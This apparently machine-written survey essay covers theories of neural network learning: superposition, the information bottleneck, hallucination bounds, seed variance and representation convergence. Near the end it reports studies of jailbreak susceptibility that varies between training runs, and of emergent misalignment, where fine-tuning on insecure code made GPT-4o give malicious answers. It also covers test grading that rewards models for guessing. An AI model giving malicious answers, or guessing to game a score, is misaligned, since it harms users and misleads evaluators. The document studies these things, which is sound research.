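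Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 tiny transformers, with 4,051 weights each. On a family of problems held out of training, the networks favoured the right cause, so they had carried over something from the other families. But after two agreeing effects they gave odds that were too low, because of how they counted evidence. Attention averaged the two tokens, which recorded only the direction of the evidence. Most of the extra strength came from the final normalisation step, which rescales each activation, because the activation shrank when the network had seen two effects. In the held-out family it shrank only 67% as much as in the training families. Bayes' rule gives the correct odds in every family, but Mohammadpour and Franke had to inspect the networks to find out why they missed them.

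### Sources that nobody can write down

In all these experiments, the researchers trained a network on the output of a source they had written. Balcells and colleagues instead prompted six existing language models with 20,000-token sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a best R² of between 0.83 and 0.99. For two families of source, the activations contained more information about the belief than the next-token probabilities could supply. Changing the belief in the activations changed the predictions to match. The data were still artificial, however, and the researchers had picked sources that the models could learn to predict well.

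Nobody knows the source that generates natural language. Shai and colleagues note that a hidden Markov model can describe any text if it is allowed infinitely many states, but this doesn't help calculate a belief. They also expect the beliefs needed for language to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a transformer could hold only a compressed version. The theory doesn't yet predict what the transformer would discard.

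*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) got around part of the problem. Gemma 2 2B wrote 400,000 short documents while a program pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The program assigned the directions places on a ring and switched at random between neighbours. This setup let Jerpelea compute the exact belief about the direction at each token. A transformer trained on the documents represented this belief only roughly, with an R² of 0.49. A control network, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere, reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the score came from recognising the directions rather than from knowing the switching rule. The average activations for the eight directions did contain a ring in the correct order, which fitted better than any of the other 2,519 orders.

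Beliefs about unknown variables are even harder to find when a model processes ordinary text. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for triangles and similar shapes in Gemma 2 9B, using a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into many candidate features. In five of 13 promising groups of features, position inside the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Only one of the five also scored well when Levinson pushed the model towards a corner of the shape. That group seems to distinguish first-, second- and third-person text, but its predictive advantage disappeared away from the corners, in the middle of the triangle, where a belief would be uncertain.

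## What follows from limits on space and information?

A transformer's residual stream probably has too few dimensions to hold everything needed to predict ordinary text optimally. The training text is also limited, and many facts appear in it only once. Theorists have used limits like these to work out how a network should arrange its features, how much its layers should forget about the input, and how often a language model must state falsehoods. Experiments have supported some of these derivations much better than others.

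### Two features in one dimension

A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. If every feature has its own direction in the activations, a layer with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular features, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can use such overlapping directions to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

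When one feature is active, it interferes with the network's readout of any feature that overlaps with it. In the smallest case, two features share one number. Suppose each feature independently has the value 1 with probability p and is otherwise 0, and the network has to recover both from that number.

The network could store only the first feature. It would then miss the second whenever that one is active, for an average squared error of p. Or it could store the first feature minus the second, and use ReLUs to read a positive number as the first and a negative number as the second. This works unless both are active, when they cancel and the network misses both, for an average error of 2p². Storing the difference is better when 2p² is less than p, which means p is below ½. At p = 0.1, its error is 0.02, compared with 0.1 for storing only the first feature.

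If errors on the second feature matter only a tenth as much, sharing is better only when p is below 1/11. Elhage and colleagues did a similar calculation for features with a range of values and compared it with networks they trained. In both, the best arrangement changed abruptly as the features became rarer or the second one became more important.

### Five features in a plane

Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, it stored only the two most important. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

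Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If feature 1 alone is active, with the value 1, and each direction vector has length 1, the readouts are

- feature 1: 1
- features 2 and 5, its neighbours: cos 72° ≈ 0.31
- features 3 and 4: cos 144° ≈ −0.81

A ReLU turns the −0.81 into zero. The network can also remove the 0.31 by subtracting a constant from every readout and lengthening the vectors to compensate. With a squared length of 1.447 and a constant of 0.447, the readout for feature 1 is exactly 1 and the other four are 0. But a feature with the value 0.5 then has a readout of only 0.28.

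The arrangement fails when the wrong features are active together. With vectors of length 1 and no constant, as before, if features 1 and 3 are both active, each has a reading of only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Feature 2, which lies between them, has a reading of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62 even though it is inactive. Such collisions happen more often when features are active more often. If each of the five is independently active half the time, two or more are active together 81% of the time, compared with 8% if each is active 10% of the time and about 0.1% if each is active 1% of the time.

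In larger networks, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features split into small groups with regular shapes. Some formed triangles, which fit three features into two dimensions, and others formed opposite pairs, pentagons or tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues relate this to the classic physics problem of how electrons settle on a sphere when they repel one another. If only one feature is active at a time and all the vectors have length 1, the loss depends only on the angles between them. Positive overlaps raise the loss, and negative ones have no effect because the ReLU removes them.

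Elhage and colleagues found these shapes by training networks and explained them afterwards, so the shapes are weak evidence for the theory. They got stronger evidence by changing the data. Starting from a pentagon of five equally important features, they made one feature steadily rarer. The pentagon stretched, and when that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution jumped to an arrangement with the other four features in two opposite pairs and the rare one left out. The jump happened where the loss of the new arrangement fell below that of the pentagon. But gradient descent often got stuck in the worse arrangement, so they had to train each network several times and keep the best result. They also suspected that the neat geometry was partly specific to their toy model.

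### Words that occur together

Most of these experiments assume that features are independent, but in real text "Christmas" is much more likely to appear near "December" than near "June". In the extreme case, two features are always active together and have to share one dimension. They would always cancel if they pointed in opposite directions. If both instead point the same way with weight 1/√2, their interference helps reconstruct them. The stored number is √2 and each readout is exactly 1, without a ReLU.

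Elhage and colleagues had found that correlated features end up side by side when there is no room to make them perpendicular. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues studied this effect using word correlations from Wikipedia in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage and trained an autoencoder on these records. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input in a narrow layer and then reconstructs it.

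Weight decay should favour the helpful kind of interference, because it requires a smaller sum of squared weights. If a network relies on ReLUs to remove interference, each word it stores needs a vector of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of words. If it uses correlations instead, by keeping only the strongest patterns of variation, the squared weights add up to the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the sums are about 10,000 and 200.

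The experiments matched the prediction. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened when Prieto and colleagues allowed 800 dimensions and came back when they added weight decay. In a smaller experiment with 12 features whose correlations ran in a cycle, the same kind of network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and in opposite pairs when it had six to ten.

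The two mechanisms can also work together on one word. The network reconstructed "Beatles" badly when the word appeared alone, but in 81% of the test passages that contained it, the other words improved the reconstruction. The ReLU suppressed false positives in similar passages that did not contain the word.

The months of the year again formed a circle, which Karkada and colleagues had derived from the same kind of co-occurrence. But correlations cannot explain the circles in networks that learn modular addition, because each pair of numbers appears only once in the data. Prieto and colleagues attribute those circles to the calculation, which needs sines and cosines. Likewise, a network they trained on the relative positions of American cities came to represent the cities' coordinates, although no pair of cities appeared twice. A circle in a trained network may therefore come from the statistics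 of its data or from what it computes. Prieto and colleagues have no complete theory of when a network will use correlations and when it will filter out interference.

### Which features are there?

The calculations above start from a list of features, including how often each occurs, how much it matters and which others it occurs with. Researchers write this list themselves for a toy model, but nobody has one for a language model, and it is not clear what would count as a feature there. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties that people can understand, but this would exclude any that we do not understand yet. They preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular.

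Interpretability researchers therefore have to search for features in trained networks, often with sparse autoencoders. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which reports features found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, credits the toy models with prompting much of this search. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to measure how much superposition a network contains. In 100 toy models, where the overlaps between features are visible in the weights, the measure tracked the overlaps almost perfectly when calculated from the weights. Autoencoder measurements matched these weight-based values less well when the autoencoder had room for too few features, or for so many that it split one feature into several, and in a language model nobody can check which of these has happened.

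We can use a limit on space to predict how a network will arrange a given set of features, but the data and the task determine which features are in that set.

### The information bottleneck

Another approach avoids the question of features by counting bits. The entropy of a variable X, written H(X), measures how uncertain we are about it. If X has N equally likely values, H(X) is log₂ N bits. The mutual information between X and another variable T is the average amount by which learning T reduces that uncertainty:

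I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

Here H(X|T) is the uncertainty about X that remains once we know T.

For example, suppose the input is one of eight equally likely pictures, four of cats and four of dogs, so its entropy is 3 bits. A layer that records only "cat" or "dog" leaves four possibilities, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit about the input. A layer with a different activation for each picture carries all 3 bits. Both layers carry 1 bit about the label Y, which is the label's full entropy.

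The information bottleneck is a constrained problem that rewards information about the label and penalises information about the input:

minimise I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

With β = 2, the layer that records only the label scores 1 − 2 = −1, the layer that records the exact picture scores 3 − 2 = 1, and a layer that ignores its input scores 0. Lower scores are better, so the best layer keeps only the information it needs for the label.

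Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that the layers of a trained network should approach this optimum. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby looked for this in small networks with up to seven hidden layers in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). Each input was one of 4,096 patterns (12 bits), and each label was yes or no. The neurons used the tanh function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. To estimate the information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into.

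Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that training had two phases. In a short fitting phase, the layers gained information about the label. In a much longer compression phase, they lost information about the input and ended close to the theoretical optimum. The researchers attributed the compression to the randomness of training on small batches of examples, and believed that it largely explained why deep networks do not overfit. If this were right, a general principle would predict what layers represent and explain why networks generalise.

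### The effect of the activation function

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, reproduced the two phases with the original code. They then replaced tanh with the more common ReLU, and the compression phase disappeared.

A single neuron shows why. Suppose that its input is −2, −1, 1 or 2, with equal probability, and that its weight grows during training, as weights usually do. For tanh we can use the 30 bins, and for the ReLU 100 equal bins from 0 to 20. The binned activation then carries this much information about the input:

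| Weight | tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 1 | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |
| 10 | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |

With a small weight, the two positive inputs, 1 and 2, give tanh values so close to zero that they share a bin. With a medium weight, all four inputs fall into separate bins. With a large weight, tanh is almost exactly −1 or 1, so the bins distinguish only the input's sign. The information estimate rises and then falls as the weight grows, which looks like fitting followed by compression. ReLU has no upper limit, so once 1 and 2 fall into separate bins, they stay separate as the weight grows.

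Saxe and colleagues also tested the other claims. Tanh networks compressed about as much when each step used all the training data, which removes the randomness. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed but still overfitted, while a linear network generalised well without compressing. The results supported part of the original intuition. When 70 of a linear network's 100 inputs were irrelevant to the task, its hidden layer lost information about those 70, but it did so while fitting the data, and its total information about the input kept rising.

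### Information that cannot change

A deeper problem with the measurements is that the binned estimate of mutual information can change while the true value stays the same. In the tanh example, the four inputs give four different activations at every weight, even if the differences are tiny. The exact activation therefore always identifies the input, so the true mutual information is 2 bits throughout.

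Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that if a network has no internal noise and its activation function always increases, as tanh does, then for all but a negligible set of weights, the information a layer carries about the input is constant when the inputs come from a finite list and infinite when they vary continuously. For Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's networks it is 12 bits before, during and after training. As Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins used to estimate the information smaller, the estimates for such a network approached that constant.

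The compression in the earlier binned estimates did reflect a real change, in which activations from the same class clustered together. This clustering is similar to neural collapse but looser. Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to each neuron, which makes the information finite and able to change. A moderate amount hardly affected performance on handwritten digits, with about 51 errors against 50 without noise. Information fell when activations from the same class clustered, because the noise made them harder to tell apart. The study also found further evidence that compression and generalisation may not be causally related.

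Recent work has not restored the original claim. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the inconsistent findings on whether compression happens to the difficulty of estimation. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reformulates the theory to avoid infinite values and reports clear compression phases where the standard version fails. This may be useful, but it uses a different quantity from the one in the original claim. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) treats neural collapse as the underlying process.

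Even the link between clustering and information is unreliable. Adilova and colleagues trained around 500 networks with built-in noise, covering eight architectures. A layer in such a network can carry little information because its clusters are tight or because its noise is strong. Overall, tighter clusters went with more information about the input, the opposite of what earlier work had suggested, but in some training set-ups the relationship reversed. The researchers suspect that how well a network generalises affects both its clustering and its information.

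The strongest evidence for two phases now comes from language models. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) followed the training of OLMo2, a family of models with published intermediate versions. In the models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, estimated information about the next token rose first. Information about the input token began to fall later, at about the time the loss levelled off. The model with 1 billion parameters went through the first phase but then drifted slowly away from the optimum. Across 47 models from several makers, the ratio of output information to input information correlated at 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks.

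These results are interesting because the models are very different from the theory's toy networks. But Conklin and colleagues use a smoothed form of binning, so their estimates presumably also reflect how activations cluster. They say the estimates are useful for comparing models on the same text, and they do not claim to measure the true entropy. A correlation among fully trained models also cannot show that compression made some of them better.

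Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how well a simple decoder can reconstruct a layer's input from its output, rather than using mutual information. They tested nine image classifiers. In seven of them, the decoder recovered nearly all the variation in the first layer's input but only 10% to 40% of the variation in the last layer's. The best predictor of recovery was generally the number of independent directions in the layer's input per output channel. Trained layers kept more of their input than layers with random weights in some architectures and less in others. How much a layer loses therefore depends heavily on its width, which engineers choose before training.

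The connection with generalisation may need a different quantity. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) isolates a part of the measured information that reflects how much the trained network would vary with its training data. This part is zero if training gives the same network whatever the sample. The paper derives a bound on generalisation from a quantity of this kind, about the weights instead of the activations.

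### Facts that appear only once

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state falsehoods fluently. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) derived a lower bound on how often this happens, using only the statistics of the training text.

Suppose the text contains ten sentences that each give someone's birthday. Four are about Ana, three are about Ben, and Carla, Dev and Elif have one each. If we remove a sentence at random, there is a 3 in 10 chance that it is about someone the other nine don't mention. We can therefore estimate that the next birthday sentence from this source has about a 30% chance of being about someone new. This method, which uses the share of items seen only once to estimate the chance of seeing a new one, goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

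A language model learns to produce text with the same statistics as its source. If it does this well, about 30% of the birthday sentences it writes will be about people whose birthdays it has never seen. It can't infer these dates from the other sentences, so nearly all its guesses will be wrong, and about 30% of its birthday sentences will be false even though every sentence it trained on was true.

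The model could avoid these errors by repeating only the ten sentences it has seen, but it would then give no probability to 30% of what its source produces. Kalai and Vempala rule this out by assuming that the model is calibrated, which means roughly that statements it gives a certain probability occur about that often in real text. Their bound covers arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts. They point out that it gives no reason to expect errors on facts that the text repeats often, such as the titles of well-known books, or on facts that follow a rule, such as sums.

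Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions. They compare generating statements with a true-or-false test that mixes equal numbers of true statements and random false ones. A language model can be used for the test by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. They proved that the model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice its error rate on the test, apart from small corrections. Anything that makes the test hard therefore also causes hallucinations, such as facts that have no pattern or an architecture that cannot express the pattern. For arbitrary facts, the minimum error rate is again roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, so if 20% of the birthday facts appear once, a model should get at least about 20% of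 birthdays wrong.

They also argue that calibration follows from the usual training objective. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above some threshold, rescaling those probabilities would lower its loss, so training should remove the discrepancy. This fits OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions until post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, made its calibration worse.

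### Why the bound does not set the rate

The theorem covers a model that imitates its training text and has no other source of facts. A deployed assistant can look up a birthday or decline to give one. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered from a small database, used a calculator for sums, and said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would imitate ordinary text very poorly, so the theorem does not apply to it.

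Current models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, asks them factual questions and records how often they guess when they cannot give the right answer. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4% (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026).

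Neither figure contradicts the bound, partly because the bound limits the share of all statements that are false, whereas Artificial Analysis leaves out the questions that a model gets right. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on six of the other ten has a guessing rate of 60%. One that answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on six of the other 60 has a rate of 10%, although it gives the same number of false answers.

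But even if we knew how many facts appeared once in each company's training text, we could not have predicted 59% and 4%. The text limits what a model can know, but the guessing rate depends on what the model does when it does not know. Kalai and colleagues attribute guessing to grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right still has a higher expected score than declining. They propose telling models the penalty for errors in advance. If a wrong answer loses nine points and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. The guessing rate would then depend partly on the penalty the examiner chooses.

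## How much do the known constraints leave undecided?

The share of facts that appear only once in a text sets a minimum error rate for a model that imitates the text, but it does not determine how often a deployed model will guess. Most constraints also leave something undecided. A network with two weights shows why this happens and what more is needed to settle what the constraints leave open.

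### One equation, two weights

Suppose a network multiplies its two input numbers by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. Its only training example is the input (1, 1) with the answer 2, so it fits the data whenever w₁ + w₂ = 2. With the loss ½(2 − w₁ − w₂)², the gradient is the same for both weights, so gradient descent moves them by equal amounts and w₁ − w₂ never changes. If the weights start at (0, 0), they reach (1, 1). If they start at (2, 0), the network already fits the data, so the gradient is zero and the weights stay there.

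Both networks output 2 on the training input. On the input (1, −1), they output w₁ − w₂, which is 0 for one network and 2 for the other, and the data doesn't determine which output is right.

Adding the starting point to the list of constraints settles the matter. From a start at (a, b), gradient descent solves

minimise (w₁ − a)² + (w₂ − b)² subject to w₁ + w₂ = 2

and the trained network's answer to (1, −1) is a − b. The learning rule has to be on the list too. A rule that adjusts one weight at a time, and adjusts w₁ until the error is gone before touching w₂, goes from (0, 0) to (2, 0).

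Someone who knows how the program draws the starting weights can calculate the spread of answers without knowing which weights it drew. If each weight starts at a random value with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the answers to (1, −1) will average 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.14.

For a real network the list of constraints gets longer, because the order of the examples and the choice of optimiser also affect the result. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared two optimisers on the same clusters of points. Gradient descent separated the classes with a straight line, while Adam found a curved boundary closer to the best possible one. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, but nobody knows how to get from the seed to the trained weights except by running the training. If the seed counts as a constraint, then behaviour follows from the constraints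 only in the trivial sense that running the training produces it. In the two-weight network, the starting weights are a useful constraint because one number, a − b, captures everything about them that matters. For a large network, we can at least ask how much the behaviour changes when only the seed changes.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, asked this about BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They fine-tuned it 100 times, continuing its training each time on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the starting weights of the added output layer and the order of the examples.

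On new examples of the same kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then used a test built to catch models that rely on shallow rules, such as assuming that a sentence follows from another if all its words appear there. That rule fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

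Despite their different seeds, the copies behaved fairly consistently on five of the test's six categories, and all 100 got 526 of the same ordinary examples wrong. They varied widely on a question that the training data probably did little to settle, much as the single example in the two-weight network left the answer to (1, −1) open. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work which found that the copies that used syntax and the copies that matched words lie in separate valleys of the loss landscape. This resembles the landscape of many distant peaks that Cao and Yamins associate with accidents of history.

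D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this problem across many applications in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. They distinguish this from cases in which a bad rule does well on the data. For example, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Since the marks did predict the diagnosis, we would expect the network to learn that rule with every random seed, whereas an underspecified failure varies from seed to seed.

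D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times with different seeds and tested it on ordinary photographs and on badly degraded ones:

| Photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

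A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was little help in predicting how it would do on the degraded ones.

D'Amour and colleagues also studied a solvable model, a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay at their random starting values. As the network and the data grow, any two such networks have the same error on ordinary data, which theorists can calculate. But the functions they compute are about as different as they can be, given that error. D'Amour and colleagues could find a small shift in the inputs that tripled one network's error and hardly affected the other's. Simon and colleagues ask for a theory of coarse averages. In this model, such a theory fully predicts the average error, but it also proves that the networks' individual answers are not determined.

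### Do larger models depend less on the seed?

The BERT and ResNet results are several years old and come from networks that are tiny by current standards. A larger model trained on far more text might vary less, and later evidence supports this for some kinds of behaviour.

Making a network larger does not by itself reduce the variation between training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned a small and a large version of BERT 1,000 times each on a task about paraphrases. Excluding the variation caused by the limited size of the test set, the error rate had an estimated standard deviation of 0.2 points for the small version and 2.1 for the large one.

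Pretraining from scratch seems steadier. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) examined 50 pretraining runs of language models with 14 million to 410 million weights and found that training generally went the same way whatever the seed, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token predictions of models trained with different seeds. The predictions first became more alike and then diverged. Those of the larger models slowly converged again, but those of the smaller models never did. The models agreed sooner and more reliably on frequent words and on grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and words with more content. This is roughly what one would expect if the data determine what a model learns wherever they contain many examples.

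*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a three-billion-parameter model improves if it is trained on an artificial bracket-matching language before real text. Across three seeds, the ordinary model's average score was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the extra training added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. An experimenter with one seed would have got the average right but could have concluded either that the extra training helped grammar or that it hurt.

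Some behaviours that matter in practice vary more. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave models with a billion parameters the same safety training. They found that which harmful requests a model refused depended more on the individual pretraining run than on the pretraining text. Repeating a run with its original seed changed which requests the model refused almost as much as using a new seed did.

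Training twice with the same seed can give different models, even though the seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. The differences come from the hardware. Graphics processors do many additions in parallel and may finish them in a different order each time, and because computers round, the order affects the result. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Stein and Raidl's example of the logistic map shows how such small differences can grow. So for a large model on ordinary hardware, even the four ingredients and the seed may not determine the result.

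### Two ways to add on a clock

Two networks can also give the same answers but calculate them differently. Nanda and colleagues found a transformer that added by rotating points around circles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this method the Clock algorithm and reports that similar networks often use a different one, the Pizza algorithm.

The Pizza takes the midpoint of two points on the circle. On a clock face, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180, so their midpoint is in the direction of 210 degrees, at 0.87 of the radius. On a clock, 8 and 6 add up to 2, and so do 1 and 1, whose midpoint is on the rim at 30 degrees. Both midpoints are on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on this line, and each of the other eleven sums has its own line. Together the lines cut the disc like a pizza. To find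 the sum, a network needs only to average two vectors and work out which line the result is on.

The method fails for 10 and 4. They are on opposite sides of the clock, so their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines meet. A network can make up for this by using several frequencies, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on another. But a Pizza network should still favour the right answer by a smaller margin for some pairs than for others, whereas in a pure Clock a candidate's score depends only on how far that candidate is from the right sum.

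Zhong and colleagues found sharp switches between the two algorithms as they varied the networks' width and attention strength. Networks often ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. The task was the same throughout, so it cannot determine the algorithm on its own.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one scheme, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In one Pizza network that adds modulo 59, a group of neurons has frequency 15, so its waves repeat every 59/15 ≈ 3.93 numbers. A neuron in this group that responds strongly to a number also responds to the numbers four above and four below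 it, so the group works much like a remainder after division by 4. Other groups repeat at other intervals, and the right answer is the one that gets strong support from all of them. Clock networks follow the same pattern.

Whether the constraints determine the algorithm therefore depends on how we describe it. If we describe it in terms of remainders, they seem to, and the theorem of Morwani and colleagues, in which every neuron settles on one frequency, helps to explain why. But the task leaves open what each layer does with two points on a circle. The networks look alike in the more abstract description partly because it omits the Pizza algorithm's weakness on pairs of nearly opposite points.

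Language models also differ in their algorithms. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Interpretability researchers had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use one set of components to find this word and that the Pythia models use a different set. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) introduces a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without knowing what it is. The method alters the parts of a network that do not affect the task, which produces many variants that should share its algorithm. If a second network uses the same algorithm, its activations should be about as similar to the first network's as the variants' activations are. The average score was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, where 1 means that comparing activations reveals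 no difference between the algorithms.

The Pythia models in this comparison ranged from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so something in their shared recipe, rather than their size, seems to have determined which algorithm they learned. This is some evidence that behaviour can be predicted from constraints. But the recipes of GPT-2 and Pythia differ in several ways, and a theorist would have to work out which difference was responsible.

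### Do large models converge?

More data can settle what one example leaves undecided. If the two-weight network must also output 0 for the input (1, −1), then w₁ − w₂ = 0, and training reaches (1, 1) from any starting point. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) use a similar argument to explain why large models might come to represent the world in the same way. Each further task rules out some representations, so few remain for a model that has to do very many tasks. The researchers add that larger models are more likely to find one of the remaining representations and that training favours simple solutions.

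Huh and colleagues' evidence includes a comparison of vision models with language models on pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found which other pictures a vision model placed nearest to it, then checked whether a language model placed the captions of the same pictures near one another. Better language models had more neighbours in common with the vision model, even though one kind of model had learned from text and the other from images. The best scores were still only about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical neighbours, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement.

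Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that whether networks' representations appear to converge depends on how one measures similarity. Some common measures rise as networks get wider or deeper, even when the representations are unrelated. One reason is that in a space with many dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular and so about equally far apart. Two networks with random representations will therefore have nearly the same pattern of distances. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores they got after shuffling the inputs. Most of the apparent convergence in measures of overall shape disappeared, but the agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

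The agreement about neighbours is real, and the argument about many tasks may well explain it, but it only weakly constrains behaviour. Two models could both represent a picture of a beagle as close to a picture of a terrier and still respond differently to both pictures. Different companies also train on overlapping text from the internet and use similar architectures, so agreement between their models doesn't prove that all good solutions must look the same.

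### The grid-cell dispute

Neuroscientists have argued about the same question for grid cells, neurons that fire when a rat in a box is at any of a set of places that form a triangular lattice. Around 2018, several groups trained recurrent networks to track an animal's position from its movements and found units that fired in similar patterns. If training for navigation produces grid cells in an artificial network, perhaps evolution produced them in the brain for the same reason, and their pattern follows from the task.

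Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained many such networks with a wide range of design choices. Most learned to keep track of position, but few developed anything like grid cells. Whether they did depended on particular choices, especially the form of the output they were trained to produce. The lattices appeared when each output unit had to be active around one spot and suppressed in a ring around it. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that little about real neurons justifies this target, and that the grid cells resulted more from the modellers' choices than from navigation.

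Sorscher, Mel and colleagues had published a mathematical theory of how the lattices arise. They replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that the theory already specified which targets would produce them. If they are right, the theory does well on one of the tests for a derivation, since changing the constraint changes the result as predicted. But their reply also means that the lattice follows from navigation only in combination with a suitable target, and navigation was the part that made the result interesting for neuroscience. To claim that the brain's grid cells follow from optimisation, researchers now have to show that the brain optimises for a target of that kind.

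### A lesson that spread

Emergent misalignment is harder to explain, because the behaviour did not appear in the training examples. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the flawed code was for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, although the code was nearly the same.

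No one seems to have derived this beforehand. Researchers knew that further fine-tuning, even on harmless data, could weaken a model's safety training. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the breadth of the change surprised its discoverers. Other researchers whom Betley and colleagues surveyed before publishing had not expected it either.

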